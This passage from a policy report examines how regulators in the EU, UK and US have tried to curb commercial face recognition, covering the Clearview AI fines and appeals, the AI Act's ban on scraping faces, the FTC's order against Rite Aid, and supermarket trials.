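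Clearview can ignore the fines because it has no office in the EU for officials to search and no known assets there to seize, and American courts generally don't collect other countries' fines. By the expected-penalty test, a €30.5 million fine that nobody can collect deters no more than no fine. The orders may have affected customers, because the Dutch regulator warned that organisations using Clearview could themselves face heavy fines, which it can collect.

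In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its executives. The executives could face prison if convicted, which would matter if they wanted to travel to Europe. No charges appear to have become public by early December 2026.

#### The British case

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview appealed, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no power over the company because its customers were foreign police and government agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that ruling, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The higher tribunal held that British law covers a foreign company whose work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, even if its customers do the monitoring.

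The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled yet. Clearview denies that its technology monitors behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also says the law does not cover services to foreign states. Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the regulator, replies that only the states themselves can claim that exemption (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

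If the regulator wins, the first tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law. Britain would then have the same difficulty as its neighbours in making the company pay.

#### The EU ban on scraping faces

The AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. Companies can't defend the practice by citing consent or a legitimate purpose, so the ban should discourage anyone from starting a company like Clearview in Europe. It is less useful against Clearview itself. The act applies to foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU or whose results people use there. If Clearview scrapes a German's photograph in the United States and sells the search to police in Florida, it may fall outside the act, though not necessarily outside the GDPR. The ban also doesn't solve the problem of collecting fines abroad.

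### Rite Aid and face matching in shops

The United States has no federal consent law for faceprints, but the FTC has used its general power over unfair business practices against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of theft. Acting on false matches, staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave. One of the people they searched was an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid should have noticed a problem when the system reported a single suspect more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 shops across the country.

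The FTC found that Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false matches in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023 it banned the company from using face recognition for security for five years and ordered it to delete the pictures and any software developed from them, but did not fine it. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, around the time a Reuters investigation exposed it, so the order was not what ended its use. The company closed its last shops in 2025, less than two years into the ban.

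The order was useful mainly as a warning to other retailers, and it has not stopped them from adopting the technology. In January 2026 the supermarket chain Wegmans used signs in its New York City shops to tell customers that it was collecting data on their faces. A 2021 city law requires such signs but lets shops scan everyone who walks in. In Britain the supermarkets Asda and Sainsbury's began trials in 2025.

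Shops can make mistakes even when their face recognition software is accurate. In 2025 two shops in Manchester told Danielle Horan to leave after the software correctly identified her. Staff had put her on the watchlist for allegedly stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for.

Retailers reply that the technology protects their staff, and some evidence supports this. A New Zealand supermarket group tested face recognition in 25 shops in 2024. An independent evaluation compared these with other shops and estimated that the technology reduced serious incidents, such as assaults and threats, by 16%. The country's privacy commissioner found the trial lawful, partly because the shops deleted almost all faceprints within a minute.

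A shop in Illinois could hardly run such a trial, since it would need a signature from every customer before scanning a face. Nobody publishes counts of the shops that use face matching in Illinois and neighbouring states. Comparing these counts would show whether retailers obey the act as carefully as doorbell makers seem to.
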